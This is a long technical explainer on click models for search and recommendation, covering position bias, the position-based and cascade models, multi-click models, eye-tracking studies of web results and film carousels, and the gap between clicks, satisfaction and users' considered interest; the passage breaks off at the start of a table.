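# Click models and misleading engagement signals in the training of recommenders and AI assistants

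## What is a click model, and why do clicks need one?

A click model is a probabilistic description of how people look through a list of items, decide what to click, and stop. Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, built the first click models for pages of web results. Recommender systems, which pick videos, products or posts for users who may not have typed a query, now use them too. *Rethinking Click Models in Light of Carousel Interfaces* (Kang, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025) describes click models as frameworks for interpreting what users do, so that an analyst can infer from real clicks how relevant the items were. The analyst needs a model because a click is ambiguous evidence of relevance. People can click only what they notice, and what they notice depends heavily on where the system put it. Search engines and recommenders learn from billions of clicks,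 so misinterpreting those clicks leads to errors in what they show next.

### From a ranked list to a training set

Suppose someone types "loose bathroom tap" into a search engine. A ranking program, or ranker, scores the candidate pages and displays the top ten in order of score. The company's servers store the query, the ten pages and their positions. An impression is one showing of one item to one user at one position, so this search produces ten. If the user clicks the fourth result, the servers record a click for the fourth impression and none for the other nine. The accumulated record of such searches is the click log.

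Real logs hold much more than clicks. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) uses a log of more than 1.2 billion sessions that the Chinese search engine Baidu collected in April 2022. The log includes the time users spent on results, whether a result scrolled off the screen, and whether the user came back to the list after clicking. In its remedies ruling in the antitrust case against Google, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described a similar Google log, a "super query log" named Glue, which holds the query, the user's location and device, everything on the results page, and the user's clicks, hovers and time on that page.

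A video feed produces a different sort of log. In *VK-LSVD*, Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues (2026) released six months of data from the short-video service of VK, a Russian social network. The data cover 40.8 billion impressions, with almost 20 million videos shown to 10 million users. Each row records the watching time in seconds, capped at 255, and whether the viewer liked, disliked, shared or bookmarked the video, opened the comments or visited the author's profile. An engagement signal is any logged behaviour that a company uses as feedback, and clicks are the most familiar kind.

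The simplest way to train a ranker on such a log is to treat every impression as an example. The input describes the item and the query or user, and the answer to predict is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the ranker so that its predicted probabilities fit the log as closely as possible, and the ranker then sorts new lists by predicted probability. Where there are no clicks, engineers must choose which behaviour counts as success. For one baseline, Poslavsky and colleagues counted any video that a viewer watched for more than ten seconds. For another analysis, they required a positive reaction, such as a like or a look at the comments, and no dislike. xAI's *x-algorithm*, the 2026 documentation for the "For You" feed on the social network X, describes a model that predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post in various ways and combines the predictions into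 one weighted score. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X had removed all its hand-designed ranking features by January 2026, so the model works from each user's history of likes, replies, shares and similar actions. Whichever signal it learns from, the new ranker produces the next log, in which the items it ranks highest have the best chance of collecting engagement.

The alternative to using clicks is to pay people to read a query and a page and grade how well they match. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), then at Yahoo, argued for clicks in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*. Grades are expensive and go out of date. The best result for "presidential election", for example, changes over time, and no company can afford to keep regrading every such query. Clicks are much cheaper and reflect what users want now.

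Clicks are also far more plentiful than expert grades. The Baidu dataset has 1.2 billion sessions, but expert grades for only 7,008 queries, covering 397,572 pairs of a query and a page. Google trains Navboost, the part of Glue that tabulates clicks on web results, on 13 months of user data, which the court equated to more than 17 years of the data that Microsoft's Bing receives. Hager and colleagues add that experts' grades may not match what users prefer, and that in some applications nobody can supply grades at all. A personal video feed is a fairly clear example, since a stranger can't grade what a particular viewer will enjoy.

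Companies still use paid judgements. Google trains its RankEmbed ranking models on a portion of 70 days of search logs plus scores from human raters, and has to retrain them to keep up with fresh data.

### What lies behind one click

The user with the loose tap clicked the fourth result. Several things had to happen before that click, and several more could happen after it. They all bear on whether the result was any good, but most of them are not recorded.

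| Step | On a search page | In a video feed | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | The engine lists the page fourth | The app places the video in the feed | Yes, though the VK data have no field for position |
| Examined | The user looks at the title and extract | The viewer looks at the screen when the video appears | No |
| Found attractive | The title makes the user want to open the page | The opening seconds make the viewer want to stay | No |
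| Clicked | The user opens the page | The viewer taps the video or keeps watching | Yes, as a click or as watching time |
| Satisfied | The page explains how to fix the tap | The video gives the viewer what they wanted just then | Only hints, such as a quick return or a like |
| Better off on reflection | A month later the user is still glad of the advice | The next day the viewer is glad of the time spent | No |

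Three of these steps have common names in the literature. Examination is when a user looks at an item, which the logs don't record. Attractiveness is the probability that a user who examines an item clicks it. Satisfaction is whether what the user found met their need, not whether they clicked. The last row has no settled name in click modelling, so we call it "considered interest", meaning what the user would endorse later, with time to think and better information.

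The first difficulty is separating attention from attractiveness. In a cleaned sample of the Baidu log, Hager and colleagues counted about eight results and 0.69 clicks per session, so more than nine in ten impressions ended without a click. In each of those cases, the user either looked at the result and declined it or never looked at it. Suppose a result gets ten clicks in a hundred impressions. Perhaps all hundred users read its title and one in ten liked it, or perhaps only twenty got that far down the list and half of them liked it. The log is identical in both cases, but the result is five times as attractive in the second. An item's position affects its clicks by changing the chance that anyone examines it, which is called position bias. A ranker that relies on the raw click rate will therefore underrate results that were low on the page. More detailed logging helps somewhat. Baidu's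 scrolling records, for instance, can show that a result left the screen, but users may not read a result even when it is in full view, and Kang and colleagues note that many applications do not record scrolling.

A second gap separates attractiveness from satisfaction. Users decide whether to click based on a title and an extract, before they see the page. Chapelle and Zhang distinguish the "perceived" relevance suggested by the search listing from the "actual" relevance of the page. They write that the two correlate strongly but differ in many cases. For example, a headline can promise more than the article delivers. Users can also be satisfied without clicking. *Incorporating Clicks, Attention and Satisfaction into a Search Engine Result Page Evaluation Model* deals with "good abandonments", in which users leave without clicking for reasons other than dissatisfaction, such as finding what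 they needed on the results page itself. About 53% of sessions in the Baidu sample had no click, and we cannot tell from the missing clicks alone how many of those searches failed.

Viewing time and quick returns are better evidence than the click alone, but they are also ambiguous. A user who comes back after five seconds may have found the page useless, or may have found the one phone number they wanted. In a video feed, watch time reflects both how long viewers stay and how soon they leave. VK's viewers spent an average of 21 seconds on each video shown to them, but people may keep watching out of curiosity about what comes next as easily as out of enjoyment. Explicit ratings would be less ambiguous, but they are scarce. Viewers pressed "like" on about one impression in 35 and "dislike" on about one in 3,400.

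Satisfaction can also differ from considered interest. Someone who searches for a remedy may be content with a page that is wrong, and a viewer may enjoy each of forty short videos but later regret the evening. Both were satisfied at the time, so both would be recorded as successes even if satisfaction were measured perfectly. This gap is especially hard to log because the later judgement may come after the session ends. Chapelle and Zhang closed a session after 60 minutes without activity, which is sensible for studying search but excludes anything the user concluded the next morning. None of the fields in the Baidu, Google or VK logs described above captures such a judgement, so a company that wanted one would have to ask users later.

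### Hidden variables

A click model treats the unlogged steps as hidden variables (also called latent variables), which the analyst assumes exist but can only estimate from their effects. The analyst first writes down how hidden events produce clicks, for example that a user clicks an item exactly when they examine it and find it attractive. Each event has an unknown probability, and a fitting program searches for the probabilities that make the logged clicks most likely.

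An analyst can estimate the effect of position because the same item appears in different places. Suppose 30% of users click a page at the top of the list and 10% click it in fourth place, for the same query and the same sort of user. The page has not changed, so the analyst can attribute the drop to position. The same reasoning applies to recommendation. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, use one notation for both, with the query as context in search and the user or the surrounding web page as context in recommendation. They warn that many different sets of parameter values can generally explain the same clicks equally well.

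The two simplest models differ in what they assume about examination. In the position-based model, the chance that a user examines an item depends only on its position. In the cascade model, users scan from the top, click the first item that attracts them, and stop. These assumptions lead to different formulas and different interpretations of the same log, but both models directly address only the gap between attention and attractiveness. Chapelle and Zhang pointed out that neither distinguishes perceived from actual relevance. The position-based model leaves out what happens after a click. In the cascade model, a user who clicks never returns to the list, which amounts to assuming that every click satisfies the user. Chapelle and Zhang added a separate variable for satisfaction, and others have since done the same. Considered interest is not among the hidden variables that Kang and colleagues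 list as standard, which are examination, attractiveness and user satisfaction.

Many papers, including that of Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, use "relevance" for the probability that a user who examines an item clicks it. A high "relevance" score in this sense is not evidence that the item was useful. In *CLAX*, which presents a software library for fitting click models, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) prefer "attractiveness" as more precise, because some models separate the appeal of a listing from satisfaction with the page it links to.

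The position-based model multiplies a number for the position by a number for the item. Kang and colleagues point out that the formula would be the same if users examined everything and simply trusted high-ranked items more, so a good fit to the clicks cannot show that the position number measures attention. Some newer click models use neural networks to learn patterns directly from the log, without hand-picked hidden variables of this kind, but this makes it somewhat harder to tell why users clicked.

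### What click models are for

People use click models for three different jobs, and a model that does one well may do another badly. The most direct job is predicting clicks. An advertising system, for instance, needs to estimate how likely a user is to click a given advertisement in a given slot. An analyst can test the model on the log by hiding some sessions, predicting their clicks and comparing the predictions with the actual clicks. Position bias does no harm in this job as long as the model predicts its effect correctly.

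Researchers also use click models to simulate users. de Rijke (2015), introducing a survey of click models written with Aleksandr Chuklin and Ilya Markov, observed that experiments with real users are often infeasible, so researchers need artificial users to test changes to a search engine. Much academic work on correcting click bias relies on simulated clicks. Researchers take a dataset with expert grades, generate clicks from a position-based or cascade model, and check whether a training method recovers the grades. The test is only as realistic as the click model. If the correction method assumes the same behaviour that the simulator produces, success shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but provides little evidence about real users.

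For training, the most important use of a click model is to estimate the quality of items. The analyst fits the model, discards the part due to position and keeps the estimate for each item. Chapelle and Zhang used such estimates both as an extra input to a ranker and as substitutes for paid grades when training one. These estimates are harder to check than predicted clicks, because the log records clicks but not quality. To check their attractiveness estimates, Chapelle and Zhang hid every session in which a page appeared in first place, estimated its attractiveness from the remaining sessions, and compared the estimate with its actual click rate in first place. They had no such check for their satisfaction estimates, whose quality they called "difficult to assess". Expert grades offer an outside standard, with the limits already mentioned. On the Baidu data, Hager and colleagues found that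 standard methods of correcting for position reliably improved the prediction of clicks but did not consistently improve the ranking as experts graded it.

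## How do the position-based and cascade models read the same clicks?

Both models rest on the examination hypothesis. This is the assumption that users click an item only if they have examined it, and that once they have examined it, its position no longer matters. Islam, Srikant and Basu (2018), in *Micro-Browsing Models for Search Snippets*, trace the idea to Matthew Richardson and colleagues, who proposed it in 2007 to predict clicks on new advertisements. Craswell, Zoeter, Taylor and colleagues formalized it in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (2008). In symbols:

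P(click) = P(examined) × P(click, given that the user examined the item)

The second factor is the item's attractiveness. The hypothesis excludes the possibility, which Kang and colleagues raised, that users simply trust high-ranked items more. The position-based and cascade models share all of these assumptions. They differ on the first factor, whether a user examined a given item.

Suppose 1,000 people search for "loose bathroom tap" and all get the same three results in the order A, B, C. A gets 200 clicks, B gets 150 and C gets 100, so the click rates are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. A may be the most attractive result, or it may get the most clicks only because it is at the top.

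### The position-based model

The position-based model multiplies θ_k, the chance that a user examines position k, by a_d, the attractiveness of item d:

P(click) = θ_k × a_d

Nothing else on the page enters the formula. Users may skip the second result and read the third. The model also has no rule for stopping, so someone who clicks A is exactly as likely to examine C as someone who doesn't, and users can click any number of the three results. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis note that the model usually comes with a further assumption, often unstated, that all clicks are independent of one another.

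The analyst calculates an item's attractiveness by dividing its click rate by the chance that people examine its position. If everyone examines the first position, half examine the second and a quarter examine the third, then θ = (1, 0.5, 0.25). A has an attractiveness of 0.20 / 1 = 0.20, B has 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.30, and C has 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40, which reverses their order by click rate. C got the fewest clicks, but under these assumptions only 250 of the 1,000 people looked at it, and 100 of those clicked.

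The analyst cannot work out the values of θ from the three click rates and has to get them from other data. Different values would change the answers for B and C. A later section describes what data would determine θ.

The model also gives a probability that a user examined an item without clicking it. Hager and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule:

P(examined, given no click) = θ_k × (1 − a_d) / (1 − θ_k × a_d)

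For C, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.9, or one in six, so about 150 of the 900 people who did not click C looked at it and declined, and the other 750 never looked. The figure for B is about 41%, and for A it is 100% because everyone examines the first position. When θ and attractiveness are both unknown, a fitting program can start from a guess at both, use the formula to estimate how many of the unclicked impressions users examined, recalculate both sets of numbers from those estimates, and repeat until the numbers settle.

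### The cascade model

In the cascade model, users scan the list from the top and leave at their first click. They never skip ahead or stop before the end without clicking.

To click the third result, then, a user must first have examined and declined the two above it. Writing a_k for the attractiveness of whatever item is at position k:

P(click at position k) = a_k × (1 − a_1) × (1 − a_2) × … × (1 − a_(k−1))

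There is no θ in this formula. An item suffers from a low position only because other items intercept users on the way down.

All 1,000 people examine A, and 200 of them click it and leave. Of the 800 who go on to B, 150 click, so B's attractiveness is 150 / 800 = 0.1875. Of the 650 who reach C, 100 click, so C's attractiveness is 100 / 650, or about 0.154. The remaining 550 leave without clicking. The ranking is the same as for the raw click rates, with A highest and C lowest, but the gaps are smaller.

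The analyst needs no outside estimate of attention to fit the cascade model. If users scan the list as the model assumes, they examined every result down to the one they clicked, or the whole list if they clicked nothing. A result's attractiveness is then the number of clicks on it divided by the number of searches in which the user reached it. This makes the model very easy to fit, but the estimate is valid only if the assumption about scanning holds.

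The same unclicked item can therefore mean quite different things under the two models:

| What the log shows | Position-based model | Cascade model |
|---|---|---|
| C clicked, B above it not clicked | 41% chance that the user examined B | The user examined B and declined it |
| B clicked, C below it not clicked | One-in-six chance that the user examined C | The user never examined C |
| No clicks at all | One-in-six chance that the user examined C | The user examined C and declined it |

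In the position-based column, C's figure is the same whether or not the user clicked B. Clicks elsewhere on the page carry no information about C in this model, so every missing click on C counts slightly against it. The cascade model counts a missing click in full if the item is above a clicked one and ignores it if the item is below. Of the 900 missing clicks on C, it therefore ignores 350, because the user had already left, and treats the other 550 as refusals.

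### What would tell them apart

Both models reproduce the three click rates perfectly, so the rates give no reason to prefer either. Moving C to the top of the list could help distinguish them, because the position-based model then predicts a click rate of 0.40 for C and the cascade model predicts about 0.154. Both predictions are above C's old rate of 0.10. If an engineer promoted C and its clicks rose by half, that would not prove C was underrated, because the cascade model predicts a rise of about that size even with C as the least attractive item on the page. Only a much larger rise would favour the position-based estimate.

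The engine could also leave B where it is and replace A. Suppose the new top result is the page most people wanted and has an attractiveness of 0.80. In the cascade model, only 20% of users now reach B, so its click rate falls from 0.15 to 0.0375. In the position-based model, B's click rate stays at 0.15 because half of all users examine the second position whatever is in the first. A result's attractiveness therefore affects the click rates of the results below it only in the cascade model.

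The two models also predict different effects from reordering the results. Under the position-based model, listing them as C, B, A would raise the total from 0.45 clicks per search to 0.60, because the most attractive result would be in the most visible position. Under the cascade model, a better order makes users click sooner but doesn't change the total. A user leaves without clicking only after declining all three results, which happens 55% of the time in any order.

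If users follow the position-based model but the engine fits the cascade model, the engine keeps A on top even though a different order would get a third more clicks. In the reverse case, an engine that fits the position-based model with these values of θ puts the least attractive result first. A's clicks would fall from 200 to about 140 per 1,000 searches, because many people would stop before reaching it.

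Even without changing the list, the analyst could learn something by looking at whole searches instead of separate click rates. If clicks are independent, the position-based model predicts that about 612 of the 1,000 searches have no click and about 59 have two or more. The cascade model predicts 550 with no click and none with more than one, so a single search with two clicks would contradict it as stated. That search would not show that C is better than A, because a small change to the cascade model can allow a second click and still rate A highest.

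### An experiment with swapped results

Craswell and colleagues ran a test like the one with moving C on a major search engine. According to *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013), the engine swapped two neighbouring results on the first page for a subset of users, such as the first with the second or the ninth with the tenth, and the researchers measured how the clicks changed. *Machine Learning in IR* (2009), a Microsoft tutorial by Bennett, Bilenko and Collins-Thompson, explains that they trained each candidate model on clicks on two results in one order, then used it to predict the clicks in the reverse order. If a model attributed clicks to a result's quality when they were due to its position, its predictions for the reverse order would be wrong.

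The experiment compared four hypotheses. Applied to the example, with B moved above A, they make the following predictions.

| Hypothesis | Assumption | B, now first | A, now second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | People look at every result, and position has no effect | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Mixture | Some people judge the results and others click blindly by rank (here, one in ten always clicks the top result) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
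| Examination | The position-based model, with half of users examining second place | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Cascade | People scan down and click the first attractive result | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The measure of fit was an entropy score, which penalizes a model more the less probability it gave to what users did. Suppose 15% of people click C after it moves to the top. The cascade model's prediction of 0.154 would score about 0.61 bits per impression, almost the lowest possible, while the position-based prediction of 0.40 would score about 0.82. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* reports the results on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the score of a baseline that ignores position, so a model that scores above 1 does worse than the baseline.

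Over more than 100,000 data sets, the cascade model had the best overall score, while the examination model barely improved on the baseline. Craswell and colleagues also tried a simple logistic regression. They concluded that neither blind clicking at the first rank nor a steady decline in attention explained the data well.

The cascade model's overall advantage came from the first few positions. Its predictions were excellent when the engine swapped the first and second results, good for the second and third, and unremarkable for the third and fourth. From the fourth result down, it did worse than the baseline. The researchers limited their claim accordingly, calling the cascade model their best explanation for position bias "in early ranks".

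Craswell and colleagues thought the failure occurred at lower ranks because position has only a small effect there and rare clicks make the data very variable. They also suggested that people have "two modes of results viewing", as quoted in a 2007 blog post, *Papers from WSDM 2008 on click position bias and social bookmark data*. In the first mode, people click the first result near the top that looks relevant. If they find nothing good there, they look over all the remaining results before choosing, which is how the baseline assumes people behave at every rank.

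*On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* proposes that the difference may lie in the query more than in the rank. Someone who types the name of a bank wants one particular page, which is usually near the top, and stops after finding it. Someone researching a medical condition may need several pages, which are harder for the engine to rank correctly. If so, the cascade model describes searches for a particular page well and research searches badly, and searches for a particular page dominate the top positions. Guo, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search*, mostly attribute the cascade model's weakness to its assumption of a single click.

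Scores broken down by rank cannot distinguish these explanations, because under all of them the cascade model should do worse further down the page. Scores for each query type would help. If query type is what matters, the cascade model should still do well at low ranks when people are looking for one particular page.

In the example, the experiment supports the cascade model's estimate of B over the position-based model's, because that comparison concerns the first two positions. It gives much less support to the cascade model's estimate of C, because it moved results only one place at a time, never from third to first, and the cascade model did not stand out at the third rank.

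The position-based model is nonetheless still widely used. Writing 18 years later, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis call it foundational and credit it with being both simple and effective. Unlike the cascade model, it can describe a search with two clicks.

### Allowing several clicks

Outside web search, the cascade model's strict rules can fail badly. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) examined a site where customers search for professionals and contact the ones they like, and found the literal model "easy to refute". Contrary to the model, some customers contacted nobody but didn't view the whole list, some scrolled back up several places, and a notable minority of searches led to several contacts. The model also implies that any item people choose is the last one they examined, so customers who scroll a long way should tend to choose items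 low on the list. But contacts dropped sharply at lower positions even in searches with a lot of scrolling.

The dependent click model, which Guo and colleagues introduced, keeps the top-to-bottom scan but lets people come back after a click. A user who declines an item always goes on to the next one. A user who clicks at position k returns to the list with probability λ_k, and otherwise leaves. The chance of a click becomes:

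P(click at position k) = a_k × the product of (1 − a_j + λ_j × a_j) over the positions j above k

Each term in the product is the chance that a user who examined position j goes on to the next one, either by skipping the item or by clicking it and returning. When λ is 0 at every position, nobody returns after a click and the formula reduces to the cascade model's. When λ is 1 at every position, everybody returns after a click, so they all examine the whole page and attractiveness equals the raw click rate. Guo and colleagues call this the independent click model.

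If half of all clickers return, the example gives an attractiveness of 0.20 for A, about 0.167 for B and about 0.121 for C. For any λ, the estimates lie between the cascade estimates and the raw click rates, so A always ranks first. Allowing a second click removes the most obvious objection to the cascade model, but it doesn't bring the estimates any closer to those of the position-based model, in which C is twice as attractive as A.

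This model still counts unclicked items above the last click as refusals, but those below it are now ambiguous. The user may have left after the last click, or may have returned to the list, read everything further down and wanted none of it, and the log is the same in both cases. Guo and colleagues simplified the fitting by leaving out the second possibility. They estimated an item's attractiveness as its clicks divided by the number of times it appeared at or above the last click, and λ_k as the share of clicks at position k that were followed by another click lower down.

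This shortcut makes the model fast to fit, but it can distort the estimates for items near the bottom. Guo and colleagues kept only searches with at least one click. In such a log, an item that always appears tenth out of ten is at or above the last click only when someone clicks it, so its clicks equal its counted appearances. The formula then gives it an attractiveness of 1 (which Guo and colleagues capped at 0.99), no matter how rarely people click it.

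They tested the model on a sample of 8.8 million searches from July 2008, fitting it on the earlier half of the searches for each query and predicting clicks in the later half. The test searches had 1.139 clicks on average and every search had at least one, so at most about 14% of them can have had more than one click, which the cascade model doesn't allow. The average was 1.31 for the rarest queries in the test and 1.07 for the most common.

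The dependent click model gave the exact pattern of clicks in a typical search a probability of about 27%, compared with about 25% for the independent click model and about 3% for a baseline that gave every result the same chance of a click. (These figures convert the average log-likelihoods of −1.327, −1.401 and −3.534 that Guo and colleagues report.) The dependent model was much better at predicting the position of the last click, as expected of a model that describes when people stop. However, the independent model predicted clicks slightly better for queries with fewer than about 30 searches in the test data.

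The narrow gap between 27% and 25% is a reason for caution about this kind of test, because the independent click model predicted ordinary clicks nearly as well without accounting for position bias. One likely reason is that results tend to keep their places from week to week. If a page was in fourth place in both halves of the log, its old click rate predicts its new one well, even if the model doesn't separate the page's appeal from the effect of fourth place. Craswell and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping results, but Guo and colleagues point out that the experiment is hard for others to reproduce because it requires control of a working search engine.

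Leaving out searches with no clicks also removed a hard case for the dependent click model. Under the model, people who decline an item always continue, so a search with no clicks means the user read and rejected the entire page. Guo and colleagues left these searches out because people in them were much more likely to have clicked an advertisement or a suggested query instead. But searches with no clicks are common, as the Baidu sample showed.

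The user browsing model drops the assumption that people always continue. It starts from the position-based model and lets the chance of examination depend on two things: the item's position and the position of the last click above it. The idea is that a long run of unappealing results makes people give up, while a recent click means they were still reading at that point. If the last click above position k was at position r, the formula is:

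P(click) = θ_(k,r) × a_d

In the user browsing model, a user can click several results, or stop halfway down without clicking any. Islam and colleagues note that people may abandon the list and rephrase their query, so a missing click far below the last one is only weak evidence against an item. The added flexibility requires more parameters. For a page of ten results, the position-based model has ten examination probabilities, while the user browsing model has 55, one for each combination of a position and the last click above it (including no click).

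Suppose that 30 of C's 100 clicks came from the 150 people who had also clicked B, and the other 70 came from the 850 who had not. C's click rate is then 20% in the first group and about 8% in the second. The position-based model predicts 10% in both groups because it treats clicks as independent. The cascade model predicts no clicks on C in the first group because it assumes that people leave after a click. If C's attractiveness is 0.40, the user browsing model can account for the difference with an examination rate for C of 50% among people who clicked B and about 21% among the others. (A full version would also divide the second group by whether they had clicked A.) The average examination rate is still 25%, so C's estimated attractiveness remains as high as in the position-based model.

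In the dependent click model, what the user does after a click depends only on the click's position. In Chapelle and Zhang's dynamic Bayesian network model, which a later section covers, it depends on whether the page satisfied the user. The user browsing model doesn't represent satisfaction and attributes the whole difference between 20% and 8% to attention. But the people who clicked B may have had a different need. If B and C are both do-it-yourself guides and A is a plumber's website, people who wanted to fix the tap themselves would find both guides more attractive than other people would, and the same difference would appear even if everyone had examined C.

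## Do people scan and click the way the models assume?

An eye tracker can record where people look, which a click log leaves out. It measures gaze position many times a second, and software picks out the fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. People take in most of what they read during fixations and very little while their eyes jump between them, so researchers usually count an item as examined if the person fixated on it at least once.

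### Eye movements on a page of web results

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, used an eye tracker to record Cornell University students while they answered ten questions using Google. Half asked for a particular page, such as the Greyhound bus route map, and half asked for a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The students chose their own queries and did not know that the researchers were interested in the results page. Thirty-four students took part in the first phase, and the eye tracker produced usable recordings for 29 of them.

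The second phase tested what happens when the ranking changes. Of 16 students with usable recordings, six saw Google's normal ranking, five saw it with the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse order. None of them suspected anything. Separate judges then ordered the results by how promising their abstracts looked. (An abstract here is the title, extract and address that Google lists for a page.)

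In the first phase, students looked at the first and second abstracts almost equally often but clicked the first far more. Attention fell with rank until about the sixth result, which was usually the last one visible without scrolling. Students who scrolled further looked at the remaining results about equally. Examination therefore depended on screen size as well as rank, so examination probabilities estimated on one device may not suit another.

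The researchers also worked out what the students had looked at before each click:

| Result clicked | Looked at 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 91% | 57% | 30% | 17% | 9% |
| 3rd | 74% | 83% | 96% | 48% | 22% |
| 5th | 55% | 64% | 82% | 64% | 100% |

The cascade model predicts that before clicking, users look at the clicked result and everything above it 100% of the time, and at anything below it 0% of the time. The tracker registered a look at the first result before only 91% of the clicks on it, so some of the shortfall above the click is measurement error. Measurement error less easily explains why students had already looked at the second result before more than half of their clicks on the first.

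The table also fits the position-based model poorly. Under that model, whether students looked at the third result should not depend on which result they clicked, but they had looked at it before 30% of clicks on the first result and 82% of clicks on the fifth. *A General Framework for Pairwise Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) explains that if people read from the top, examination at different positions cannot be independent, because someone who has reached a low result has probably seen the ones above it. On average the students did read from the top, which supports the cascade model's account of reading order but not its account of where people stop.

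### Trust in the top result

Students may have clicked the first result more often than the second because it was better, or because Google had put it first. To separate these explanations, Joachims and colleagues compared cases where the judges preferred the first abstract with cases where they preferred the second. The counts below cover pages where the student clicked exactly one of the two results.

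| Ranking shown | Judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

The better abstract got 34 of 36 clicks when it was first and 9 of 24 when it was second, whereas its share would have been the same in both places if position had no influence. The 2005 paper concluded that "users have substantial trust in the search engine's ability" to judge relevance, which it called trust bias. If this is right, the examination hypothesis is wrong.

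The counts do not quite establish that students trusted Google's ranking. In the first phase, 43% of clicks on the first result came before the student had looked at the second. Someone who clicks the first result because it looks good enough never compares the two, and needs no special trust in Google. The cascade model, which does not include trust, predicts the same pattern. If the first result has an attractiveness of 0.30 and the second 0.40, 30% of users click the first and only 28% (0.70 × 0.40) click the second. A cleaner test would count only the students who had looked at both results before clicking. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, an extended version of the work by Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), concludes more cautiously that position has a substantial influence on clicks, and offers trust only as a conjecture about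 the cause. A later section covers attempts to correct for trust bias in training.

The researchers also found evidence of a second effect, which they called quality bias, when they reversed the ranking. Students noticed that the results were worse. They clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80, and further down the page, at an average rank of 4.03 instead of 2.66. But they also settled for weaker results. The abstracts they clicked had an average rank of 2.45 in the judges' ordering, where 1 is the best on the page, compared with 2.10 under the normal ranking.

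Both click models predict that reversing the list lowers the quality of the results people click, even if their standards stay fixed, because it puts the worst results where people look first. The drop therefore doesn't show that people lower their standards when the alternatives are poor, though they may. In the earlier example of the loose tap, the position-based model gave A the lowest attractiveness and C the highest. A receives 200 of the 450 clicks when it is at the top, but 50 of 600 when the order is reversed.

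### Clicks as comparisons

Whatever their cause, both effects make a click on its own poor evidence that a result is good, because whether people click also depends on where the result appeared and what else was on offer. Joachims and colleagues therefore proposed treating clicks as choices among the available options. They drew an analogy with revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer what consumers value from what they buy when they could have bought something else.

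Their main rule is called "Click > Skip Above". If a user clicks result C after skipping A and B above it, the rule records that the user prefers C to both, but not whether C is any good. In the first phase, 80.8% of these preferences agreed with the judges, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% agreement between two judges. Accuracy was 79.6% with the top two results swapped and 83.0% with the page reversed. The rule is robust because it produces a preference only when a user skips a higher result, so a habit of clicking whatever is on top produces none.

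Other rules did worse. One assumed that people prefer a result they clicked later to one they clicked earlier, and it was right only 29% of the time on reversed pages. Another assumed that people prefer a clicked result to the next one down. It scored 84.1% in the first phase, but that makes the rule look better than it is, because Google's order was already mostly right. The rule would have scored 62.4% even if users had blindly clicked the top result every time.

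Every preference that "Click > Skip Above" records favours a lower result over a higher one, so a ranker could satisfy all the preferences from a page by reversing the order of the results. Training needs something else to preserve the original order. The rule also relies on the cascade model's assumption that people have seen the results they skip. The table of looks supports that assumption fairly well for the result just above a click and less well for results further up.

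### Ten rows of films

Streaming services such as Netflix usually show carousels rather than a single list. Carousels are titled rows of items that viewers swipe sideways, stacked so that viewers can also scroll down. *RecGaze* (De Leon-Martinez, Kang and colleagues, 2025) contains the first published eye-tracking data for this layout. The researchers asked 87 people in Bratislava and Amsterdam to choose a film on each of 30 screens modelled on the Netflix homepage. Each screen had ten genre rows of 15 films, ordered from most to least popular. A row showed five films at a time, and a swipe replaced them with the next five.

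At that point the only published click model for carousels was Rahdari and colleagues' version of the cascade model. In it, people read the row titles from the top until one appeals to them, then look only along that row from left to right until they find a film. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, checked this model against 2,375 of the RecGaze screens and found that people behave quite differently.

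Before choosing a film, participants had looked at nearly every film on the first page (a set of five) of each row above it. In the chosen row, they had looked at nearly everything up to the end of the page where they clicked. Kang and colleagues call this an L-pattern because on a map of the screen it forms a thick vertical band with a thin arm along the clicked row. Participants had usually also looked at films to the right of the one they chose, which a left-to-right cascade model does not allow. The pattern is less certain for films that participants had to swipe to reach. Only 63 of the 150 positions had ten clicks or more, and the researchers used a statistical model to smooth the figures for the others.

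People also seemed to neglect the row titles. They fixated on the first film in the top row on 91% of screens and on that row's title on only 26%. The title was the first thing they looked at between 2% and 15% of the time, depending on the row. This is strong evidence against a model in which the title decides whether people look at the films, but weaker evidence that titles have no effect, because, as de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riding the Carousel*, people can take in a genre label with their peripheral vision. The same ten genres also appeared on every screen, and a poster often makes the genre clear.

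*Riding the Carousel* examines the order in which people's eyes fixated on items. Most moves between rows went down to the next row, and for most of the page people skipped a row only about once for every ten moves to a neighbouring one. At the top, though, they went back and forth, moving from the second row up to the first 2,309 times and down to the third 2,701 times. They tended to read the first page of a row from left to right. After a swipe they read from right to left, probably because the swipe button was on the right and their eyes were already there.

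### Does position still matter after people have looked?

The examination hypothesis implies that people who look at a film are equally likely to click it wherever it appears. Each film appeared in only one place, so Kang and colleagues could not test this on individual films and instead compared rows within a column. The order of the genres was random, so the films in second place in the first row should be about as appealing as those in second place in the sixth.

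| Column | Row 1: clicks / screens with a look | Row 6: clicks / screens with a look | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
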